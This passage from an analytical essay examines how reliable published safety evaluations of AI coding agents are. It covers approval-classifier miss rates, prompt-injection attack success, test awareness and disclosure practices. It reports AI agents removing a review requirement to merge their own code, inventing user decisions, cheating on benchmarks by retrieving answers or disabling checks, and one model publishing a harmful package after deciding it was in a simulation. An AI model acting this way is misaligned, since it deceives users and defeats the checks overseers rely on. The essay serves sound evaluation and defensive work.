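| All four | 142 | 115 | 81% |

Deleting stored files accounts for 68% of the misses. Without that task, the overall miss rate would be 64% (37 of 58). The 81.0% miss rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks tested, and a team that never asks an agent to delete stored files shouldn't expect the same rate.

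A developer who mostly asks for code changes in their own repository is probably more like Anthropic's employees than like Ji and colleagues' test user, so 17% is the better starting point, though it is uncertain because it comes from 52 cases. For an engineer who asks an agent to tidy up a cluster shared with colleagues, the figure is likely to be closer to 81%. The 70.3% is useful mainly to someone judging the classifier by itself, such as a company that already protects the remaining actions in another way.

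Many users do both kinds of work. If both rates held for them, a weighted average would give their overall miss rate:

expected miss rate = (share of routine unsafe actions × 17%) + (share of ambiguous ones × 81%)

The miss rate would be about 23% if a tenth of a team's unsafe actions came from ambiguous requests in shared systems, and 49% if half did. The tenth and the half are shares of unsafe actions, not of all work, so a team that seldom does operations work could still have a high miss rate if most of its unsafe actions come from that work.

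Ji and colleagues also ran the same agent on the same prompts with permission checks bypassed. It completed 38 of 128 tasks safely (29.7%), compared with 42 (32.8%) in auto mode, a difference small enough to be chance. Auto mode helped most with restarting services, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19 of 32.

A result can also fail to carry over from one product to another. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and rightly added to its August post that the figures there apply only to Claude Code. People use general-purpose apps and coding agents for different tasks, so a miss rate measured on shell commands may not hold for the tasks people give a general-purpose app.

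### Attackers who adapt

Unlike an ordinary user, an attacker tries to defeat an approval check and can reuse whatever works. If the best of 72 test attacks succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker can use that one or look for a better one. The best attack anyone could devise therefore succeeds at least as often as the best one tested, so a fixed set of attacks gives a lower bound on vulnerability. If none of the test attacks succeeds, that lower bound is zero, and an untried attack could still have any success rate.

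The 0.4% upper bound from the 720 failed attempts applies only to attacks of the same kind, so it does not contradict this. The success rate of the best attack does not predict how often users will suffer one, because most files and web pages contain no attack.

Two tests of Claude Opus 5 without auto mode illustrate how much the attack success rate depends on the attacks. In Trajectory Labs' evaluation, the rate would be 0.28% even if both likely successes against Claude models without auto mode were against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 3.7% without auto mode and zero with it on a separate set of 129 browser scenarios. The two rates without auto mode differ by a factor of at least 13. Differences in the products and tools may explain some of that gap, but it is still a reason not to treat either percentage as a fixed property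 of the model.

An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. On a general injection test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The success rate per attempt could be much lower. It would be 0.13% if every case were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, but 2.0% if the successful attacks worked every time. Real attackers can often try again, and an instruction planted on a popular page may reach many agents at once. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who reaches 1,000 agents has a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the agents' responses are independent.

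Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned on an older model, but an attacker could tune attacks directly on Opus 5 with auto mode on. Later in August, a security researcher's targeted attack on this combination succeeded in up to 80% of runs, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He ran each of three variants only five times, so the exact rate is uncertain, but even a few successes show that Trajectory Labs' finding of zero successful attacks did not mean the combination was immune.

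The day after Anthropic published its prompt-injection results, Willison asked for "more independent confirmation" of them. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he worried that a hidden instruction could still make an agent do something harmful. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. In March he had also objected that AI-based defences are non-deterministic, so blocking one attempt does not guarantee that they will block the next. Restricting access avoids that problem if the restriction holds, though it limits what the agent can do.

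Anthropic's claims are more cautious in the details than in the headline. Its August post says that auto mode relies on classification and doesn't eliminate risk, and that the injection results measure the underlying model, not every safeguard in a real deployment. The Next Web reports that the researcher behind the August attack paraphrased Anthropic's reply to him as calling auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". That is a reasonable description of an approval check, but a much weaker claim than many readers would take from a score of zero.

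Defenders can adapt too. In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the held-out attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

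The result on the held-out set is good evidence that the changes did more than make the classifier memorise particular examples. But Apollo's attacks were fixed before the retest. In an adaptive test, Apollo would have searched again for weaknesses in the strengthened classifier, and the results would have included how much effort it took to find one. Anthropic itself cautions against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

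### Systems that change between test and use

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with Auto-review tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the versions available on 17 July. A footnote to the 7 August announcement says that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which "could change the results". The 5.83% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore already out of date for anyone using the new version, and nobody can tell whether the new rate is higher or lower without repeating the test. Anthropic was right to include the footnote, but a reader who saw only the two percentages would have missed it.

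The same applies to results unfavourable to Anthropic. Since Ji and colleagues tested auto mode in April, its classifier has moved to a newer default model, and Anthropic says it can also check a repository's current state before a destructive git command. These changes could well have lowered the 81.0%, especially for branch deletions. Repeating the test would be fairly cheap, because Ji and colleagues published their code and all the prompts, and their auto mode run cost $16.09 and took about six hours.

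To know whether a score still applies, a reader needs the model, the harness version, the settings and the date. For an approval check, the reader needs to know which models the agent and the reviewer run on, because they may differ. In March, Claude Code used Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewing classifier whatever model the user had chosen for the agent, so a report that named only the agent's model would have left out the one used for the safety decision.

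Model and harness versions can also be incompatible. Davidovich and colleagues had fixed Claude Code at version 2.1.206 for their tests when Opus 5 came out. That version did not recognise the new model, and requests failed before the agent produced any usable response. The team excluded those failures, ran Opus 5 on version 2.1.220 and recorded the exception. Counting the failed runs as safe would have given Opus 5 a perfect safety score without testing its behaviour.

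According to Davidovich and colleagues, Claude Code first recognised the public name of Opus 5 in version 2.1.219, but Anthropic's footnote gives version 2.1.205 for an evaluation that included Opus 5. Anthropic may have had early access to the model under another name, or run Opus 5 later on a newer version, but it doesn't explain the difference. An outsider trying to repeat the Opus 5 test therefore wouldn't know which setup to use.

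A test can run in a different mode from the one requested without an obvious error. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a repository's settings file cannot turn auto mode on. Claude Code ignores the instruction and uses its built-in starting mode. In interactive terminal sessions, that has been auto mode on every plan only since version 2.1.283. An evaluator with an API account could use the same settings file in the test repository and get auto mode on a recent version but not on an older one. If auto mode is selected but unavailable, the session starts with manual approval. With nobody there to answer the prompts, the agent might do very little, and the evaluator could mistake this for good performance by the classifier. The log should therefore record the active mode as well as the one the evaluator requested.

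The test date matters as well as the version number because, when the review runs on Anthropic's servers, the company could change it without the user installing a new version. That makes an old result harder to reproduce, even for someone who has kept the old software.

A stable capability score across software updates is no reason to assume a stable safety score, because two versions can complete tasks almost equally well and have very different safeguards. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Opus 5 solved 34 of 45 tasks using a Claude Code release from September 2025, within one task of its results on a release a year newer. With only 45 tasks, the 95% interval for that score is wide, at 61% to 86%. The two releases also differ in their safeguards, since the older one predates auto mode.

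### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. A model might behave more carefully because it suspects someone is checking, or take more risks because it believes nothing in the test is real.

Some of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents fit the second pattern. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. According to *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a newsletter article that draws on Anthropic's July report, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful software package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on fifteen real systems.

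The agents did not always stop when they believed a target was real. In four other runs, a Claude model recognised that it had reached a real company's system and carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A third, unreleased model worked out that its target was real and stopped. These cases make it hard to assume that test awareness always improves a safety score. However, they don't measure how often models recognise tests, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect the true cause of its behaviour.

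The direction and size of the bias depend on two differences. Let *a* be the share of sessions in which the model believes it is in a test, *h*ₜ the rate of harm in those sessions and *h*ᵣ the rate in the others. The overall rate is:

harm rate = a × hₜ + (1 − a) × hᵣ

If *h*ₜ and *h*ᵣ are the same in testing and in use, subtracting the rate in use from the rate in the test gives:

bias = (a in the test − a in use) × (hₜ − hᵣ)

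For example, a model might suspect a test in 40% of evaluation sessions and never in real use, and cause harm in 1% of the sessions where it is suspicious and 5% of the others. The test would give a harm rate of 3.4%, while the rate in real use would be 5%. If the two harm rates were swapped, the test would give 2.6% and the rate in real use would be 1%. The test is unbiased if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion does not change what it does.

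An agent can also mistake real use for a test. If a developer's repository is full of placeholder names and dummy data, the agent could take a live database for part of an exercise. Removing every trace of artificiality from a test would therefore make it less like some real work.

A comparison between two arms does not automatically cancel the bias. In this invented example, a safeguard has no effect on a model's behaviour except to make it more suspicious of a test, perhaps because block messages look artificial:

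| | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sessions in which the model suspects a test | 20% | 60% |
| Harm rate when it suspects a test | 1% | 1% |
| Harm rate otherwise | 5% | 5% |
| Overall harm rate | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The safeguard appears to reduce harm by 38%. If users' repositories never made the model suspect it was being tested, with or without the safeguard, the reduction in real use would be zero.

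Evaluators can search the agent's reasoning for statements that it may be in a test, but this misses suspicion that the agent doesn't write down. Comparing harm in the suspicious sessions with harm in the rest can also mislead, because an unusually tempting opportunity may have made the agent suspicious. A better experiment would keep the scenario the same and change only the cue that it is a test. For instance, evaluators could run a properly isolated copy of the cybersecurity exercise and include the statement that everything is simulated in only half of the runs. That would measure the effect of the statement, though the agent might still suspect a test without it.

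The model behind an approval check may also detect tests. A planted dangerous command unrelated to the rest of the session may look artificial, which could make the model more likely to block it. Testing the model on real actions from ordinary sessions reduces this risk. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from such sessions, though the sample is small.

### What happens in real sessions

Studying ordinary sessions largely avoids the problem of test awareness, because the agent is doing real work for a user. In August 2026, a research team published an analysis of 8,600 such sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from the team's own use of coding agents. The team looked for "overselling", which meant giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supported, and "monitor evasion", which meant weakening a test, review or other check on the agent's own work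 without permission.

The team found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. In one case of overselling, a tool for interviewing the user returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each and saved them as the user's choices. In one case of monitor evasion, an agent removed a repository's review requirement, merged its own code and then restored the requirement.

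Claude Opus 5 graded the transcripts using a detailed rubric for each behaviour. A session counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production. The researchers refined the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen sessions and compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe label and decide whether to overturn it, and they reviewed the disagreements themselves.

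This procedure was meant to limit false alarms, and it probably did. But rechecking only the severe labels can only lower the measured rate, because it can't catch severe cases that Opus 5 missed. The researchers acknowledge that misleading omissions were harder to detect than false statements. They also counted a session as severe only when the transcript contained strong evidence, and the transcript often didn't show how much a skipped test mattered. The true rates could therefore be higher than 2%, at least under the team's definitions.

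The monitor evasion rate also depends heavily on which users were sampled. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained unusually explicit review rules. If that user contributed only a small share of the sessions, leaving out those cases would lower the rate to about 1%. But many sessions had no review step for the agent to evade. The rate among sessions with a review step must be higher than the overall 1.9%, so a team with strict review rules may see more evasion than the average suggests.

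Neither figure measures how often agents act unsafely overall. Overselling is a false or unsupported report, with or without an unsafe action before it, and the figure for monitor evasion excludes harms such as deleting a colleague's data. People whose sessions are in a public dataset may also work differently from other developers. The researchers caution against comparing models, because users chose different models for different tasks.

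The study has no arm with a safeguard switched off, so it can't show that auto mode, Auto-review or anything else reduces these behaviours. It suggests that an experiment with such an arm is practical. To detect a fall from 2% to 1% with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 2,300 independent sessions in each arm, far fewer than for harms that occur once in thousands of sessions. Because one user can account for so many cases, it would be safer to randomise by user rather than by session, and to recruit more users than this calculation gives.

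## What can be checked when the data are unpublished

Outsiders can do arithmetic on the numbers Anthropic and OpenAI published to catch some errors and see how much the missing information could matter. They can't reread the 52 overeager actions behind Anthropic's 17% miss rate or the synthetic cases behind OpenAI's recall figures, as they can the sessions in SWE-chat, which is a public dataset.

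### Five levels of disclosure

| Level | What the company provides | Errors an outsider can find |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | A percentage or ratio | Impossible values and contradictions with the company's other figures |
| Counts with methods | Totals, counts for each arm and category, definitions, versions | Arithmetic errors, missing cases, small samples, unfair comparisons |
| Sample transcripts | Some sessions, with their labels | Doubtful labels, broken tools and unrealistic tasks, if the sample includes them |
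| Full data | Every case, transcript and label, plus the grading code | Rare errors, faults in the grader, cases wrongly left out |
| Supervised access | Private data, for approved reviewers only | Potentially all of the above, but other readers must trust the reviewers |

A company can disclose some results in more detail than others. Anthropic gave counts for its study of paid testers, so readers can work out how often the testers and auto mode missed the same command. It gave only percentages for flagged production sessions. OpenAI described the categories behind its recall figures but didn't say how many cases each contained.

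### Percentages that fit no whole number

A classifier either catches an action or misses it, so the number of misses in a set of 52 actions must be whole. Nine misses out of 52 is 17.3%, which fits the 17% that Anthropic reported for auto mode's full sequence. Anthropic reported 6.6% for the fast filter alone, but no whole number of misses gives that rate, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%.

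This check comes from psychology, where researchers often average whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) named it for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". To test a reported mean, multiply it by the number of participants, round to the nearest whole number, divide by the number of participants, and compare the result with the reported mean. One of the paper's invented examples also has 52 participants, with a mean rating of 6.28. Multiplying gives 326.56, which rounds to 327, and 327 divided by 52 is 6.29 to two decimal places, so a mean of 6.28 is impossible.

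Brown and Heathers searched 260 recent psychology articles and found 71 with numbers they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one inconsistent value. For the 21 more serious cases, they asked for the data, and in nine the researchers supplied data or checked the details themselves. All nine articles contained a reporting error. The causes were mostly mundane, such as a misreported sample size, missing answers or a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. In one case, some of the apparent inconsistencies arose because Brown and Heathers had misunderstood how the researchers built a scale.

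The 6.6% could have an equally mundane cause. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since a model's answers can vary from run to run. Seven is the fewest runs that could give 6.6%, with 24 misses in 364 judgements (7 × 52). If Anthropic also averaged seven runs for the full sequence, the 17% would mean 61 to 63 misses in 364, not necessarily 9 in 52.

Anthropic may instead have tested the filter on a different set, since 4 misses out of 61 rounds to 6.6%. The full sequence's 17% would then have to come from another set, because no whole number out of 61 rounds to 17%. Leaving out a few unusable cases can't explain the 6.6%, because no total below 61 gives that figure. A typing error is also possible.

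The mismatch is therefore a reason to ask Anthropic for an explanation, but it doesn't prove an error. The answer would matter little, because the filter missed far fewer actions than the full sequence did, whether the filter's count was three, four or an average of 3.4.

The test works best on small samples. With 52 cases, only 53 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages are possible, so a wrong figure would usually fail. About half of the whole-number percentages are possible, so the match at 17% is only mildly reassuring. With 1,000 cases or more, every one-decimal percentage is possible. The other figures in Anthropic's table come from sets of 1,000 and 10,000, so they would pass this test even if they were wrong.

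Several scores from the same test are easier to check together. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a method that searches for one set of counts that fits every score after rounding. Their open-source package, *mlscorecheck* (2023), automates the search. The human check of Ma and colleagues' grader would pass, because 48 correct detections, five false alarms and two misses give both the 90.6% precision and the 96.0% recall. When no counts fit, Fazekas and Kovács conclude that either the scores or the assumptions about the experiment must be wrong, and the outsider may have made those assumptions.

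### When the totals don't add up

A result that looks like cheating may come from a clerical error. SWE-bench (2025) compared solutions submitted to its benchmark, in which agents fix real bugs, with the official ones. On one version of the benchmark, an average of 6.7% of a submission's solutions matched exactly, but for one submission the figure was 78.7%. That submission's file contained 2,236 solutions instead of the 500 the test called for, probably because someone had uploaded the wrong file, with official solutions mixed in. The grading program had used only the correct 500, of which 16 matched.

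The team's explanation doesn't quite account for the 78.7% match rate. That rate on 2,236 solutions would be about 1,760 matches, but 16 plus all of the other 1,736 solutions is only 1,752. The script may have skipped a few entries. The submission file was public, so anyone can check the discrepancy.

The totals in OpenAI's snapshot of internal use add up, but the approval rate doesn't match the headline figure. The snapshot has 713 approvals out of 720 requests to leave the sandbox, or 99.0%, while OpenAI's headline approval rate for such requests is 99.1%. No whole number of approvals out of 720 rounds to 99.1%. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot "illustrative", so they probably scaled down a larger sample and rounded the results.

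The two headline approval rates, 99.1% of escalated actions and 99.93% of all actions, are consistent with each other. Together they imply that roughly 7% to 9% of actions left the sandbox, and the share in the snapshot is 7.2%.

### Bounds when a denominator is missing

Trębacz and colleagues give no sample sizes for their recall figures. If each figure is a single count, the granularity test gives the smallest set that could have produced it:

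| Measure | Recall | Smallest set that fits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overeagerness | 90.3% | 28 of 31 |
| Prompt injection, three categories | 99.3% | 133 of 134 |
| MonitoringBench [Hard] | 96.1% | 49 of 51 |

The real sets may well be much larger, which would make the results more precise. With 31 overeager cases, the 95% interval for recall would be 75% to 97%. With 1,000, it would be 88% to 92%. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number of cases behind each measure.

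The footnote that lowers prompt-injection recall to 90.2% has the same problem, since the number of deletion, tampering and other cases it adds is unknown. Recall on the added cases could be anywhere from 0%, if they made up about 9% of the combined set, to about 90%, if they made up nearly all of it, though 0% is very unlikely.

Best-case and worst-case bounds also help when some sessions have no label. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) excludes sessions from its unsafe-action rate if the grader found no violation but left some judgements unresolved. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, leaves out missing and unreadable scores. Both rules are reasonable, but a reader needs to know how many sessions they removed. If *u* of *n* labelled sessions are unsafe and another *m* have no label, the rate for all sessions must lie between:

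lowest rate = u / (n + m)

highest rate = (u + m) / (n + m)

In this invented comparison, the safeguard appears to cut unsafe sessions by about half:

| | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sessions run | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sessions labelled | 950 | 900 |
| Unsafe sessions among those labelled | 80 (8.4%) | 36 (4.0%) |
| Lowest possible rate | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Highest possible rate | 13.0% | 13.6% |

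In the worst case for the safeguard, all 100 of its unlabelled sessions were unsafe and none of the other arm's 50 were. The safeguard would then have raised the rate of unsafe sessions from 8.0% to 13.6%. That assumption is extreme, but graders may well fail more often on long or unusual sessions, where more can go wrong. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* tracks unlabelled sessions, and reporting their number in each arm lets readers see how much they could change the result.

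### What only transcripts show

Published numbers can be consistent with one another and still measure the wrong thing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found this when it searched its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. In an overview from November 2025, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. Their definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

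Graders have recorded successes for agents that did not solve the task as intended. Some agents found the answers. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough and submitted the secret string it found there. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. Other agents exploited the grader. o4-mini disabled the check that exposed a bug instead of fixing the bug, and GPT-4o flooded a server with random data instead of exploiting a particular vulnerability.

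CAISI used a model to search the transcripts, and people confirmed each successful case. The search may have missed some cases, so the reported rates are lower bounds. The rates were 0.3% of logs on Cybench, 4.8% on an internal version of the vulnerability test, and 0.1% for lookups and 0.2% for grader exploits on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figures are consistent with whole numbers of cases, since five models attempted 498 tasks each, and 2 and 5 cases out of 2,490 round to 0.1% and 0.2%. All five grader exploits came from o4-mini, so that model's rate was 1.0%.

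Cheating can also be far more common. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding agent, that found 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. This figure isn't directly comparable with CAISI's rates because it is a share of successes, comes from a different benchmark, and was graded by Cursor's own audit agent. But someone who saw only the pass rates couldn't tell whether almost none of the successes were shortcuts or most of them were.

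Shortcuts make an agent look more capable in these tests of ability, but a fault in a safety test can make it look safer. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from several evaluation bodies, describes an unexpectedly low Cybench score. In the transcripts, agents refused key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. In a safety test, stopping halfway could pass for safe behaviour. The guide also mentions AgentHarm, a safety benchmark whose error messages displayed a folder named "benchmark", from which the model could have inferred that it was being tested.

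Evaluators can't rely on an agent's own account of its behaviour in place of unpublished data. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing its capability results.

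A small random sample of transcripts can reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If a fault affects 5% of sessions, 20 random transcripts have a 64% chance of including at least one example. If it affects 0.2%, the chance is 4%. These probabilities don't apply if the company picks the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend combining random sampling with a deliberate search for odd cases, such as suspiciously short successes. A company could do something similar by publishing a random sample plus every session its grader labelled unsafe.

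Full data can reveal errors that the original researchers missed even after reading their own logs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) released the logs of 21,730 agent runs with *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which compares agents on nine benchmarks. Before the release, they read parts of these logs and found agents looking up answers and booking flights with the wrong credit card. They also found leaked test data in one agent's examples and threw out its results.

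A year later, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found more in the public files. On an airline customer-service benchmark, the grader ran only if a conversation ended in certain ways. A general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently, so the grader scored only 51% of them and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Liu graded the unscored conversations by the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning the agent. On the tasks he compared, the agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with an agent built for that benchmark.

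The original 30% looked plausible, and no arithmetic on the scores would have exposed the fault. In a safety test, a similar fault could leave unsafe sessions ungraded but counted as safe. Another error doubled the listed cost of many runs, in one case from $74.99 to $149.98. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed both errors and a third within five weeks of Liu's report. They added warnings but left the original numbers in place.

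### Tests that go unreported

Even perfect data from one test can mislead if the company ran several and published the best. Suppose it tests a useless safeguard in five ways, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a gain by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one spurious gain is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23%

Suppose a company runs five safety tests on its coding agent and publishes only the one that shows a gain. Every count will be correct and every transcript real, even if the gain is due to chance. The five tests could be five benchmarks, or one benchmark with five definitions of harm. A reader who knew about all five could ask for stronger evidence from each. Lowering the chance of a spurious gain to 1% per test would reduce the chance of at least one across the five to about 5%.

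A company can also get a favourable result without luck, by choosing which benchmark to use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agent-safety benchmarks give contradictory rankings, so a company could truthfully cite the one on which its product does best.

OpenAI's headline recall for prompt injection covers three categories out of at least five. OpenAI doesn't say whether it chose the three before seeing the results, though they may simply be the most serious attacks. There are ten ways to choose three categories from five, and some choices would have given a lower figure. A footnote gives the combined result, so readers can see how much the choice mattered. A list of every test the company ran, including those it abandoned, would let readers see how much selection affected its other figures.

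### Whether an unpublished result deserves any weight

A sceptic could argue that readers should ignore figures without public data altogether:

1. A result supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false.
2. Without the data, outsiders can't rule out mistakes, generous labels or selective reporting.
3. A company would therefore be able to publish a good figure for its safeguard whether or not the safeguard worked, and it would do so.
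4. So a good figure is just as likely either way and deserves no weight.

This argument uses a sound standard of evidence, and outsiders can't rule out the problems it raises. Its weak point is the claim that a good figure is equally likely whether or not the safeguard works. Companies do make mistakes and choose flattering tests, but a good result is usually harder to get from a bad safeguard than from a good one. Inventing a figure is also risky, because employees may object and customers may notice that the product doesn't work.

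Suppose a good figure has a 90% chance of appearing if the safeguard works and a 60% chance if it doesn't. A reader who initially thought the safeguard was 50% likely to work should raise that to 60% after seeing the figure, so the figure is weak evidence. A sceptic who says it is no evidence would be right if both chances were 90%, because the reader would then have no reason to move from 50%.

A result that makes its publisher look bad can deserve much more weight than a flattering one. Suppose a company would report a serious weakness 20% of the time if the weakness existed and 2% of the time, by mistake, if it didn't. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the weakness existed should be 91% confident after seeing the report. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic's 17% miss rate and OpenAI's admission that red-teamers misled its reviewer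 are more informative than either company's best score.

A company might admit a modest weakness to make its other claims more believable, or leave a worse one unpublished. Anthropic's 17% is therefore good evidence that the March classifier missed a substantial share of overeager actions, but weaker evidence that the true share was no higher than 17%. A reader who followed the sceptic's rule would discard this result along with the flattering ones, which seems like a mistake.

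### What companies could release instead

The good reasons for keeping some test data private usually apply to particular prompts, transcripts or attacks, and seldom to the counts.

User privacy is the strongest reason for withholding transcripts of real work. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a system for recording agents' work, examined five months of one developer's coding sessions. It found 1,326 records containing strings that looked like passwords or access tokens, spread across 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 were the developer's own prompts. The rest were the agent's messages and tool calls, so removing what the user typed would not have made the transcripts safe to publish.

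A company can still publish counts, its grading rubric, and redacted samples from users who consent. In *Soei*, a search of the redacted records found no credentials. But a search that uses the same patterns as the redaction filter would miss the same secrets, so a person should also read the samples. Redaction should preserve who owned what. For example, if "colleague A" replaces a name throughout, a reader can still tell that the agent deleted someone else's branch.

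Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers may tune their systems to it and agents may find the answers online. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests sharing transcripts from a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. *ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace-style tasks, keeps a frozen held-out set and recommends rotating scenarios or delaying their release. Companies could publish old test cases after replacing them.

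An attack that works against the current product could help criminals, so a company has good reason to hold it back until there is a fix. The company could still publish its rubric, the number of attacks in each category and examples that are no longer dangerous. Knowing how many deletion cases OpenAI tested would hardly help an attacker, so the risk of misuse doesn't justify leaving out the sample sizes.

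Companies may keep customers' code or product usage figures secret for commercial reasons. CAISI suggests that evaluators who can't share transcripts describe their test configurations and how they reviewed the results. Companies can also publish rates instead of sensitive totals. For its comparison of production sessions, Anthropic could publish the number of flagged sessions per 100,000 in each mode without revealing the total number of sessions.

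A company can also commit to a private test in advance with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice nobody can find a different file that gives the same string. The company puts the cases, labels and analysis plan in one file and publishes the hash before running the test. It can later give the file to a reviewer, who recalculates the hash to check that nothing has changed. If the file is short enough to guess, the company should add a long random string before hashing it.

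If a company publishes a hash of its labels and main measure before seeing the results, it can't quietly change them afterward. The company could still commit to five tests and reveal only the best one, so each hash needs a public entry listing which test it belongs to and when the results are due. The hash also can't show whether the labels are right, so a reviewer still has to read the cases.

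## Testing by outside parties

An outside tester can check evaluation data that a company keeps from the public by reading the cases, rerunning the tests and disputing the labels. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring an outside firm may change only part of that practice, because a company can truthfully call a test "third-party" even if it paid for the test, chose which version to test and decided which results to publish.

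### Six questions about independence

Who pays for a test matters because the tester may hope for more work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that payment never depend on the result. They add that this is not enough, since a tester may still expect future contracts or continued access to depend on a favourable finding. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI testing firms would struggle to keep each client below that share because there are so few frontier companies. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired one firm, Irregular. A firm with only those three clients, each paying the same, would get a third of its income from each. One remedy, proposed in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund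 Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, is for the companies to pay into a common fund.

The choice of test designer matters because the designer decides which harms to look for. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of checking a company's preferred ones. Access to the test cases also matters, since a company can tune its product to cases it has seen. The choice of grader matters most where consent is ambiguous, as in the branch-deletion example, because a lenient grader can record a miss as an acceptable action.

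Giving outside testers the right to publish protects readers from selective reporting. Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually grant outsiders non-public access under confidential contracts, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Whoever chooses the version of the agent to test could also pick one that customers don't use, or settings that favour one product.

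The two outside tests in Anthropic's August announcement come out differently on these questions:

| Question | Apollo Research's pilot | Trajectory Labs' evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Not disclosed | Anthropic commissioned it |
| Who designed the test? | Apollo | Trajectory Labs, apparently |
| Did Anthropic see the cases? | It saw one set but not the other | No |
| Who graded the results? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
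| Who published the figures? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Which version? | Not disclosed | The latest public releases on 17 July |

The main strengths of Trajectory Labs' evaluation were its secret cases and its choice of versions. Anthropic could not have tuned auto mode to scenarios it never saw, and using the latest public releases left little room to pick a weak version of Codex. The attacks had been optimised against a Claude model, so they may have been more effective against Claude than against OpenAI's models, which would have put Anthropic's products at a disadvantage. But Anthropic may also have fixed the older model's weaknesses in its newer ones, which would have favoured Anthropic.

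The terms were weaker on payment and publication. Anthropic chose the firm and wrote the public account of the results, including the zero for auto mode. Readers don't know whether Trajectory Labs could have published a bad result over Anthropic's objection. Trajectory Labs' *AI Red Teamer*, a job advert apparently from the same firm, describes the company as a "stealth" startup working with leading AI companies. It requires applicants to have broken through the safeguards of frontier models. That is the right skill for the job, but the firm's secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge its methods and how much it depends on particular clients.

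### Apollo's two-week pilot

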